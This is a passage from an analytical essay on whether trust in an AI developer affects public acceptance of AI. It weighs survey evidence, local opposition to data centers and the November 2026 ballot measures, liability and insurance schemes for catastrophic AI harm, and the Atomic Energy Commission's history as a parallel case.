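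Comparable experiments on AI developers seem to be rare, if they exist at all. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment to study preferences about AI regulation, and separately measured trust in government, the United Nations and technology companies. A similar experiment could test premise 2 by describing one AI system for reading medical scans, stating its error rate, and telling different groups that a company, a government laboratory or a university had trained it. Giving every group the same error rate would make participants less able to treat the developer's name as a clue to accuracy. If acceptance still differed, the likely cause would be the developer.

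### Evidence about AI

Most of the evidence about AI comes from surveys. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. People with more trust in institutions had stronger emotional trust in the Chinese model DeepSeek and judged its competence more favourably relative to ChatGPT. The sample was largely young people and students, and patriotism could explain both their trust in institutions and their trust in DeepSeek.

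The result also poses a problem for the proposal. Huang and colleagues defined institutional trust as confidence in the country's system of governance as a whole, while DeepSeek is a company. If trust in the state carries over to the products of companies under its authority, the state need not develop AI itself. The same paper cites studies closer to the case of a public developer, in which trust in local government and political leaders carried over to AI systems that governments use. But a government agency can use a system it did not train, so even these studies concern deployers more than developers.

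The wording of survey questions can also make trust in an institution appear to carry over to its technology when it does not. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured trust in AI companies separately from trust in AI technologies such as chatbots and robots. But one question about companies was whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. Someone who thinks nobody can control advanced AI would answer no, however honest and skilled they believed the creators to be. Their measured trust in companies would then be lower partly because of their view of the technology.

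General attitudes seem to matter for AI as they did for GM food. In data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, *Conditional Values* found that optimism about science and technology was the strongest overall predictor of thinking AI is good for humanity, and among the leading predictors in every country. Trust in particular institutions mattered more in some places and groups than in others. The paper also describes how people who think human institutions are corrupt or biased may welcome AI as a replacement, which runs against premise 2. It cites an experiment on content moderation (the removal of harmful posts) in which distrust of other people could increase trust in AI. For such people, a more trusted government would make AI less appealing.

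People would therefore probably accept AI somewhat more if they thought better of its developer, but the effect looks modest and is likely to vary by country. The best evidence for an effect comes from the vaccine experiments, while the results of Poortinga and Pidgeon and of Frewer and colleagues are the best reasons to expect it to be small.

### Distrust that people have good reason for

Even if trust in an institution greatly increased acceptance of its technology, that effect might be undesirable. Onora O'Neill argues that people should trust only the trustworthy, which implies that some distrust is worth keeping. Distrust leads people to ask for inspections, refuse doubtful products and vote for safeguards, and a popular but careless developer would face less of that pressure. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, similarly question the "deficit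 view" of public trust, in which low trust is a fault to be repaired.

Supporters of the proposal can accept this and reply that the new institution is supposed to deserve more trust than the old one. An institution that must pay for the harm it causes and answer for its decisions has stronger reasons to be careful, and people have less reason to distrust it. Distrust can also harm people, as when a patient refuses an accurate AI scan because she wrongly thinks the developer is hiding its errors, and may miss an early diagnosis as a result. Supporters can therefore say that they aim to make the developer safer and let people see that it is, which would lower distrust.

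People may not notice an institution's duties or record. If trust in a developer mostly follows general feelings about AI, popularity is a poor guide to which institution should develop it, and supporters would do better to choose one for its duties and record, even if public trust took years to follow.

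## Whether public support decides which projects go ahead

Premise 3 is that public support affects which projects governments and communities allow. In the United States, public opposition has helped stop many planned data centers, which house the computers that developers use to train and run AI models. Yet construction has roughly doubled in a year. Public opinion seems to matter a great deal to particular projects but much less to the growth of AI as a whole.

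### Two sources of legitimacy, and social licence

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected by a decision had a say in it. Output legitimacy depends on whether the decision solves problems that people care about. Residents might accept a new bypass because they voted for it, or because it cut traffic. A state-run AI developer could claim some input legitimacy through elections, while a company would have to rely mostly on results, such as useful products and tax revenue.

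A social licence is the informal consent of the people a project affects, on top of any permit the law requires. The term comes from mining, where a company with valid permits could still face protests and blockades. Nobody issues a social licence, so a company may learn that it lacks one only when people object.

Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which draws on Washington Post reporting, reports that Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, believing that the zoning allowed data centers. Residents objected, even though data centers had provided about 39 percent of the county's budget, and in October Amazon agreed never to build any there. Residents' opposition was not the only factor, because county officials also disputed Amazon's reading of the zoning and the company wanted to avoid a lawsuit.

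Approval by an elected body may not be enough either. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers, and that voters overturned the decision by about 80 percent. A state developer therefore couldn't assume that people would accept its projects just because they had elected the government.

### Why people oppose data centers

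Data centers are a good test of whether public support decides which projects go ahead. They need land, electricity and permits, so the public has several chances to refuse them, whereas towns don't vote on whether a company may train a model.

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026 found that 66 percent opposed new data centers in the United States and 72 percent opposed one in their own community (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In Georgia, a poll of 1,000 likely voters for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that month found that 61 percent opposed more data centers, with opposition at 79 percent among Democrats and 47 percent among Republicans. Opposition has also become stronger. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reported that the share of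 voters who would strongly support a local data center fell from 13 to 4 percent in a year.

Much of this opposition has little to do with who develops AI. Lundry cites a national survey by the pollster TrueDot in which the most common worry about data centers was higher electricity bills (23 percent), followed by harms from AI (15 percent), strain on the grid (15 percent) and water use (13 percent). A public laboratory's data center would use as much electricity and water as a company's. A government could promise to pay for the extra power lines itself, but it could also make companies pay for them.

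Attitudes to AI play some part in local support for data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that voters who thought AI would help society were more open to a data center nearby. A more trusted developer might therefore win over some opponents, if that trust improved their view of AI.

### How opposition reaches a project

Local permits give the public its most direct say in whether a project goes ahead. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room built for 80, and the council unanimously rejected a data center less than two weeks after the plan became public, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). TechRadar cites a count of more than 530 counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned data centers. Some acted without a specific proposal to consider, including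 Independence County in Arkansas, which adopted a moratorium (a temporary ban) that lasts through 2031, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

State governments have been slower and more cautious. By August 2026, legislators in 15 states had proposed moratoriums, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon* (2026). New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for data centers that would draw more than 20 megawatts. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued a narrower order, which covers only those drawing 50 megawatts or more. MultiState reported that Maine's governor vetoed a state moratorium. Voters there then approved seven local ones in November.

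In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced bills for a national moratorium. A House committee voted 52 to 0 for a milder bill, which would make large data centers pay for their own grid upgrades. That bill would address the most common complaint without stopping any construction.

Courts can help either side. In Oregon, the largest teachers' union and conservation groups are among those suing local officials over tax breaks for data centers. Developers have challenged moratoriums, and Mondaq notes that several places have withdrawn or replaced their moratoriums in response. State law also often protects projects already approved.

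Governments can refuse to buy a project's products, sell it land or give it tax breaks. If a city stops buying an AI product under public pressure, the developer keeps its other customers. Oregon's governor stopped a company from buying state land for a data center in Salem, and the developers submitted plans for privately owned land. Virginia has kept its tax breaks for data centers, which cost the state an estimated $1.9 billion in revenue, according to T&D World's *State-by-State Shifts in Data Center Regulations*.

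Staff and investors can also withdraw their support for a project, even if most of the public doesn't back them. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for AI to analyse drone footage after thousands of its employees protested, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Freedom Bunker reported that the investment firm Blackstone sold its stake in three Virginia data centers in 2026 amid local anger, but a sale only changes who owns the data centers.

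### How many projects opposition has stopped

Estimates differ widely because the organisations that track data centers count different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) gives its total for 2025, and its own *Q1 2026* report and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give its figures for the first two quarters of 2026. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only projects that companies cancelled after sustained opposition. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gave a much lower estimate for the third quarter.

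| Period | Source | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | PYMNTS | Blocked or delayed | not stated | about $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | McLaren | Halted | not stated | $64 billion |
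| July to September 2026 | Heatmap | Cancelled | not stated | about $130 billion |
| January to September 2026 | Heatmap | Cancelled | not stated | at least $260 billion |

The third-quarter estimates differ by a factor of two. Johnson (2026) reported in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* that another tracker, Relae, found only 16 projects stopped that quarter. Heatmap thinks its own total is probably too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

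The totals may also exaggerate the effect of opposition. A delayed project may still open, and a company may cancel an unpopular one because it cannot get enough electricity or money. The totals also don't show how many projects moved. If a company cancels a data center in Ohio and builds the same one in another state, the trackers count a cancellation even though the country loses no computing power. Still, Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled, and other causes are unlikely to explain all of those cancellations.

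### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and the side favouring restrictions won 46, by Lundry's count. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 measures, of which the same side won 40. The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for independent reviews and public hearings on large industrial projects. Many of the successful measures were milder than a ban, and several applied only to data centers above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period.

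It is much less clear whether data centers decided races between candidates. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but only 3 percent of the 1,952 registered voters in a TrueDot survey named data centers as their most important issue. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in a low figure.

TrueDot also ran an experiment that explains part of the disagreement. It asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent reported an influence. Because the split was random, the wording is the likely cause of the gap. NBC's 56 percent probably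 overstates the effect in a similar way.

Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had supported a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from the other party. They did not say how many such candidates lost, and Democrats did well across the country, so the count doesn't show how much data centers affected the results. CBS News found that most voters who opposed a local data center chose Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted mainly for Republicans.

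Politicians can change policy because they fear an issue will cost them votes, whether or not it would. According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but announced a halt to data center permits before the election. Abbott still lost to a Democrat who promised a moratorium. Cleanview calculated in *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) that nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Those states hold 41 percent of the country's planned data center capacity, so the opposition's largest effect may be still to come.

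### Growth despite distrust

AI has nevertheless grown quickly while trust has fallen. Gallup found that Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell between 2025 and 2026. Heatmap reported that the largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on AI and data centers in 2026. Cleanview used satellite images to track construction and found that developers had started building 38 gigawatts of data center capacity in twelve months, twice as much as in the previous twelve. In all, 58 gigawatts was under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating.

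Construction starts fell by 28 percent in the third quarter of 2026, from a record 11.7 gigawatts to 8.4. But that was 55 percent more than a year earlier, and October was the second-biggest month on record. The decline is therefore weak evidence that opposition has slowed the industry, though new restrictions would mostly affect projects that haven't started yet.

People also use products whose effects on society they dislike. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally. Someone who uses a chatbot at work adds to demand for data centers but may still vote against building one nearby.

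National policy has often gone against majority opinion. Reuters (2026) reported a June poll in which 64 percent of Americans disagreed that building data centers rapidly was mainly a good thing, while the Trump administration was telling federal agencies to speed up permits. Fortune reported that President Trump has also opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, though most Americans think it is moving too fast.

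This is probably because a national election covers many issues. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritise in 2027, 10 percent of voters chose data centers and 38 percent chose the economy. A voter who dislikes data centers but cares more about prices may support a candidate who wants to build them. A local measure covers only data centers, so the same voter can reject them without giving up anything else.

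### Whether projects need support to start, to last or to be justified

People who say that AI "needs public support" may mean that a project needs public support to start, to last or to be justified. The evidence has different implications for each claim.

Projects do not generally need public support to start, since companies have begun many that most people oppose. Organised opponents can threaten a project that needs a local permit, but it can go ahead if people are indifferent. Premise 3 therefore holds in a narrower form. Reducing distrust could help projects that need a site or a vote, provided distrust was the reason people objected. It would help much less with training a new model, which does not require a comparable local vote.

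It is harder to judge whether projects need public support to last, since much of the construction is recent. Voters can change the conditions under which data centers operate. In 2025, Georgians angry about electricity bills voted out two members of the state's utility commission, according to AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). But opposition can also benefit existing data centers. Limits on new construction reduce their competition and may let their owners charge higher rents, according to National Law Review. The disputes over nuclear waste sites and GM crops in Europe have lasted longer and provide better evidence on whether projects need support to last.

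Whether projects need public support to be justified is a moral question, so counting cancellations or votes cannot settle it. Someone who cares most about input legitimacy would say that a town's residents may refuse a data center even if their fears about water are mistaken. Someone who cares most about results would ask what everyone else would lose, including patients elsewhere who might have benefited from research run at the data center. Both would have to consider who should get a vote, because a data center's noise affects its neighbours, while the models inside it may affect people in every country.

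## What it means to take on the risk

Premise 4 is that an institution can take on the risk of development in a way the public can see. "Taking on risk" can mean paying for failure, being legally liable for harm, having a duty to prevent harm, or being politically answerable. An institution can do one of these and leave the rest to others, so a promise to "take responsibility" for AI may cover less than people assume.

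### The four burdens

Taking on the risk of developing AI can mean losing money when a project fails, as when a government funds a model that never works well enough to use. It can also mean legal liability, which is owing damages to the people a project harms. A government can bear the financial losses without much of the liability. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for damages only where Congress allows it, and the law excludes many claims about officials' policy choices. Someone harmed by a public laboratory's model might therefore have a weaker claim than someone harmed by a company's.

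Whoever has the duty to prevent harm must test and monitor the work, and stop it if necessary. One body can have this duty while another pays for accidents. Private contractors run many of the US government's nuclear sites, and their staff do the daily work of preventing accidents. The government indemnifies the contractors, which means it promises to pay damages they would otherwise owe. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) recommended keeping this indemnity unchanged.

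Political answerability means having to explain a failure to voters or their representatives, who can remove the people in charge. It is separate from paying for the damage, so a minister may lose office over an accident even if an insurer, who never faces voters, pays every claim. Voters could also blame a government for a disaster that it had said was someone else's job to prevent. David Sacks, a former technology adviser to President Trump, said that companies have the main responsibility for making AI safe, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

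Governments already pay for some failures without having agreed to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls the government society's "de facto insurer of last resort" because it cannot credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or let a critical industry collapse. An explicit commitment to cover these losses would show the public who pays and let the government set conditions in return, such as security requirements or a regular premium.

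### Why liability alone gives too little reason for care

Suppose that a developer has $50 billion in assets and is considering a release with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. To find the expected harm, one multiplies the harm by its probability:

expected harm = 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion

developer's expected payment = 1% × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

A court could order the developer to pay the full $500 billion, but the developer would be bankrupt after paying $50 billion. Liability alone therefore gives it only a tenth of the financial incentive it should have to prevent the harm. If $2 billion of extra testing would remove the danger, the testing would be well worth it for society. A developer that considered only its own damages would skip the testing, because it would reduce its expected damages by just $0.5 billion.

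Now suppose the government promises to pay everything above $10 billion. Victims would receive full compensation, but the developer's expected payment would fall to 1% × $10 billion = $0.1 billion, and taxpayers would bear the other $4.9 billion. The developer would have even less financial reason to pay for testing. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss.

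The effect of the government's promise to pay depends largely on the amount of harm at which it begins. If the government paid only for harm above $50 billion, victims would still be compensated in full, and the developer's expected payment would stay at $0.5 billion.

The example considers only the effect of liability, but real developers have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and their staff's consciences. Their shareholders may also have more to lose than the damages the company would pay. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 valued the company at more than $1 trillion, and a disaster could destroy most of that value.

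Compulsory insurance could increase that contribution. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. The law would cap the damages and require developers to insure themselves up to the cap. A developer's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap would not necessarily add moral hazard. If the cap in the example were $200 billion, a premium equal to the expected claims would be 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion, four times what the uninsured developer expected to pay.

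The premium encourages care only if it falls when the developer becomes safer, so the insurer must judge how dangerous a model is. Because insurers would have so few past disasters to learn from, Trout expects them to inspect developers, as nuclear insurers inspect power plants. Insurers might also fund safety research. Competing insurers have little reason to pay for research that helps their rivals, but Trout thinks AI insurers would almost certainly have to pool their money to offer cover at all, so they would not be competing.

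### Harm that nobody can compensate

The example also treats all harm as something money can make up for. Courts award damages to bereaved families, but that doesn't bring anyone back, and after millions of deaths no company could pay even the usual awards. After human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate or sue. A writer for the news site Common Dreams pointed out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all rely on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards.

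For the worst outcomes, then, only the duty to prevent harm has much value. In practice, that means official permission in advance, independent testing, and someone with the power to halt the work. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US senators were negotiating a bill in September 2026 that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

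Damages might still help before a catastrophe happens. Trout and colleagues describe a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to increase punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe. If a developer's model helped someone make a pathogen that infected only a few people, the developer would still exist and would have to pay for having risked a pandemic. But this works only if a near miss comes first, and a court would have to estimate how much worse the accident might have been.

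### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power, which companies were reluctant to build while an accident could ruin them. It combined private insurance with a government promise to pay further damages, up to a fixed limit. Reactor owners later took over the government's layer through a shared pool. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* sets out how the scheme worked in 2025:

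1. A plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion altogether.
3. If that may not be enough, they can owe another 5 percent, about $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to more than $16 billion.
4. Congress then decides whether to provide more.

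The second layer gives each owner a financial interest in the safety of everyone else's reactors. The industry also pays before the public does, which limits moral hazard. But the cap protects the industry from the cost of the largest accidents. The Fukushima accident cost Japan far more than $16 billion.

Trout and colleagues describe the government as the scheme's third layer, but victims aren't guaranteed any government money. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that Congress would have to approve any payment above the cap. The public would therefore find out who was paying for a very large accident only after it happened.

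The scheme has paid out little so far. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The insurance pools paid $151 million in the Act's first 43 years, according to the American Nuclear Society. This shows the scheme can handle a modest accident, but no American accident has come close to testing the shared pool. Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065.

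### The vaccine injury program

In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop making it, and officials feared shortages. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Under the Act, a person who believes a covered vaccine injured them must file a claim with a government program before suing the manufacturer. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes the vaccine caused it.

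A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the awards, which had passed $5 billion by 2025. Claimants can reject the program's decision and sue, but under a 2011 Supreme Court ruling they cannot argue that the manufacturer should have designed the vaccine differently.

The program divides the burdens more sharply than Price-Anderson. A public fund compensates victims, manufacturers must still make their vaccines to the required standard, and health officials answer politically for the result. The tax doesn't depend on how safe a manufacturer's product is, so it doesn't reward extra care. Regulators must therefore push manufacturers to take care by testing vaccines before approval and monitoring them afterwards.

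A similar fund for AI would suit injuries that affect people one at a time, such as those caused by a faulty diagnosis. It would suit a catastrophe less well, because thousands of large claims could arrive at once, before any tax on AI products had raised enough money to pay them.

### Whether legal protection feeds distrust

Critics of both schemes have asked why a safe technology needs legal protection. Opponents of nuclear power have treated the liability cap as an admission that the plants are dangerous, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines, has argued that the 1986 law removed manufacturers' incentive to make vaccines safe. If many people reason this way, a government that took over AI developers' liability could increase the distrust it meant to reduce.

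There is little direct evidence that protection has this effect. For much of the 2010s, about 95 percent of American kindergartners had the main required vaccines, so the 1986 law did not prevent high uptake. But school entry rules helped keep the rate up, and parents can vaccinate a child while resenting the manufacturer's protection.

People dislike such protection for AI companies. According to SoylentNews, the campaign group Secure AI found that 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The group opposed a bill that would have limited developers' liability, and it asked only about an exemption. People might react differently to a scheme that also guaranteed compensation for victims. To test whether protecting a developer makes its AI seem more dangerous, researchers could describe the same AI system to two groups, tell only one that the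 government had indemnified the developer, and ask both how dangerous the system seemed.

### AI insurance in late 2026

AI developers cannot currently buy enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which would pay for less than a thousandth of the harm in the example (CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Policies written specifically for AI have limits of about $50 million. The head of Testudo, which insures AI risks, said the largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance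 Question*).

Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS, a Washington policy institute, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI. So far, many insurers have only secured the option to exclude it. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry is exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market could grow as it did for cyberattacks. Their view is plausible for everyday errors, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

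For larger losses, CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a scheme modelled on Price-Anderson. Under this scheme, developers would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool the next tens of billions, and the government any losses beyond that. Trout and colleagues favour a similar order and warn against copying the US terrorism insurance program, which is a plain subsidy and appears to have created moral hazard. They also suggest a non-profit insurer owned by the AI developers, which would have reason to police its members.

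The nuclear model fits AI imperfectly. Owners of 95 reactors can share a $15 billion bill at $158 million per reactor, whereas five AI developers sharing a $20 billion bill would owe $4 billion each, perhaps just as the disaster was driving away their customers. Another difficulty, raised in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), is that people may dispute what counts as an "AI incident". A radiation leak has an identifiable source, but if criminals use a model to plan an attack, a court may struggle to decide how much the model contributed.

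AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which could bring in money from outside the industry. Investors put up money in advance and earn high interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues doubt that such bonds could supply much of the cover. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover, and someone must still assess the risk before investors will buy them.

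### Bills to extend or limit liability

American lawmakers disagree about whether AI developers should carry more legal liability or less. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. These include events that kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. Developers could not use contracts to shift this liability to other businesses. Strict liability would make cases easier for plaintiffs to win, but the developer in the example would still have only $50 billion to pay with.

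An Illinois bill, SB 3444, used almost the same thresholds for the opposite purpose. It would protect developers from liability for such disasters if they had published safety reports and had not caused the disasters intentionally or recklessly. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Backing Law That Protects It When AI Causes Mass Deaths* that OpenAI supported the bill and said this approach would reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Publishing a report costs far less than compensating victims, so the bill would remove much of the pressure that liability puts on developers and add little to replace it.

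Other states have considered rewarding developers that pass outside safety checks. CSIS describes an Ohio bill under which a developer that passed an independent check would be presumed not liable. A victim could overcome that presumption only with strong evidence that the developer engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the checkers or hid a serious risk. Connecticut has enacted a milder pilot, starting in July 2027, in which passing a check counts as evidence in court. Either approach could reward prevention if the checks are demanding, but weak checks would give developers unearned protection.

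Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). For now, victims rely mostly on ordinary negligence and product liability law, which courts have not yet applied to an AI catastrophe.

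### Whether share offerings should wait

Some critics argued that AI companies should not sell shares to the public until someone had agreed to carry these burdens. The Common Dreams writer wanted Congress to delay such offerings until licensing, independent testing, liability rules and financial backstops were in place. Part of the argument concerned limited liability, which caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. The state grants it on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm companies do to others, but none of these would yet do so for an AI catastrophe.

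The writer also feared that selling shares would make a pause harder. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of that under contracts it could not cancel. Once pension funds owned the shares, millions of households would have a reason to oppose slowing down. New York City's pension funds track a share index that would include Anthropic, so they would automatically become long-term investors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*.

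Supporters of the offering thought investors could make the company safer. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) argued that shareholders would want reliable information about AI safety, and that lawmakers could require independent audits of safety controls, as they already do for many companies' financial controls. Brad Gerstner, an Anthropic investor, said "the market knows how to price risk" (Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*).

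Gerstner's point holds only for the risk to investors. In the example, shareholders have reason to worry about losing the company's value, but the harm beyond that falls on other people and doesn't lower the share price further. Audits could still help, because they would reveal dangers to regulators and the public as well as shareholders.

Anthropic went ahead with its IPO in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Legal experts told NPR that concern for the share price could affect safety decisions, such as whether to delay a risky model. Congress had not created the backstops the critics wanted. It may face the question of whether to create them again in 2027, when OpenAI is expected to list its shares, according to Reuters' *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*.

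## What nuclear power shows

Nuclear power is a good test of how much it matters who develops a technology. For eight years after the Second World War, the US government did roughly what the proposal recommends. It controlled a dangerous technology, developed it in public laboratories and answered to voters for the results. It then began to share the work with private companies. By 1974 the agency in charge had lost much of its credibility, and Congress broke it up. In Finland and Sweden, by contrast, companies owned by the nuclear industry persuaded towns to accept the most dangerous waste.

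### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to manage it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that the few opinion polls from the early days of nuclear power showed strong public support. Walker and Wellock were historians at the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, though they often criticise the AEC.

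Congress let private companies build and own reactors from 1954, largely because it feared falling behind other countries. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to make weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Companies hesitated, partly because the plants were expensive, and leading Democrats in Congress threatened to make the AEC build plants itself if industry was slow. Strict safety rules could therefore have discouraged the private plants the AEC wanted, and it would probably not have faced any consequences of lax rules for years.

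In 1956, a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers found too little information to be sure that it could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the advisers' report to Michigan's governor. Its members approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. Part of the fuel melted in 1966, but the accident did not harm the public.

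Congress reacted in 1957 by requiring public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the advisers' reports. Its staff had also considered putting promotion and regulation in separate agencies, but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. A government that trained frontier AI models might also struggle to staff an independent regulator.

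### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor's core stays hot after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more water or the core may melt. The AEC had relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in any radioactivity. But utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melting core might break through the containment. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had barely tested. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC then lost credibility in several steps:

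1. It diverted money from safety research on existing reactor designs to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that it considered a national priority.
2. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core 9 inches long. Steam pressure kept the water from reaching the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break.
3. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and withheld information even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and was also seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder.
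4. In June 1971 it published interim safety rules, before its own task force had finished studying the problem.
5. News of the tests got out, and critics called for a halt to licensing. The AEC agreed to public hearings, which began in early 1972, took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

The AEC may have been right that its reactors were basically sound. A real core was 144 inches long, the model differed from a reactor in other ways, and the hearings led to only small changes in the rules. But the hearings revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about those rules. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* records that Daniel Ford, a leading critic, testified that he was astonished by how many people held views quite different from the official one. The AEC had risked its reputation by hiding a result that it might have been able to explain.

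By 1971, concessions did little to win back critics of nuclear power. In 1969, two scientists at a laboratory funded by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had argued that the permitted level of radiation would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year if everyone in the country received it. Most radiation experts thought they greatly exaggerated the risk. The AEC nonetheless proposed in 1971 to cut permitted releases from plants by a factor of about 100, but many critics doubted it would enforce the new limits. This response fits Slovic's asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to destroy than to create.

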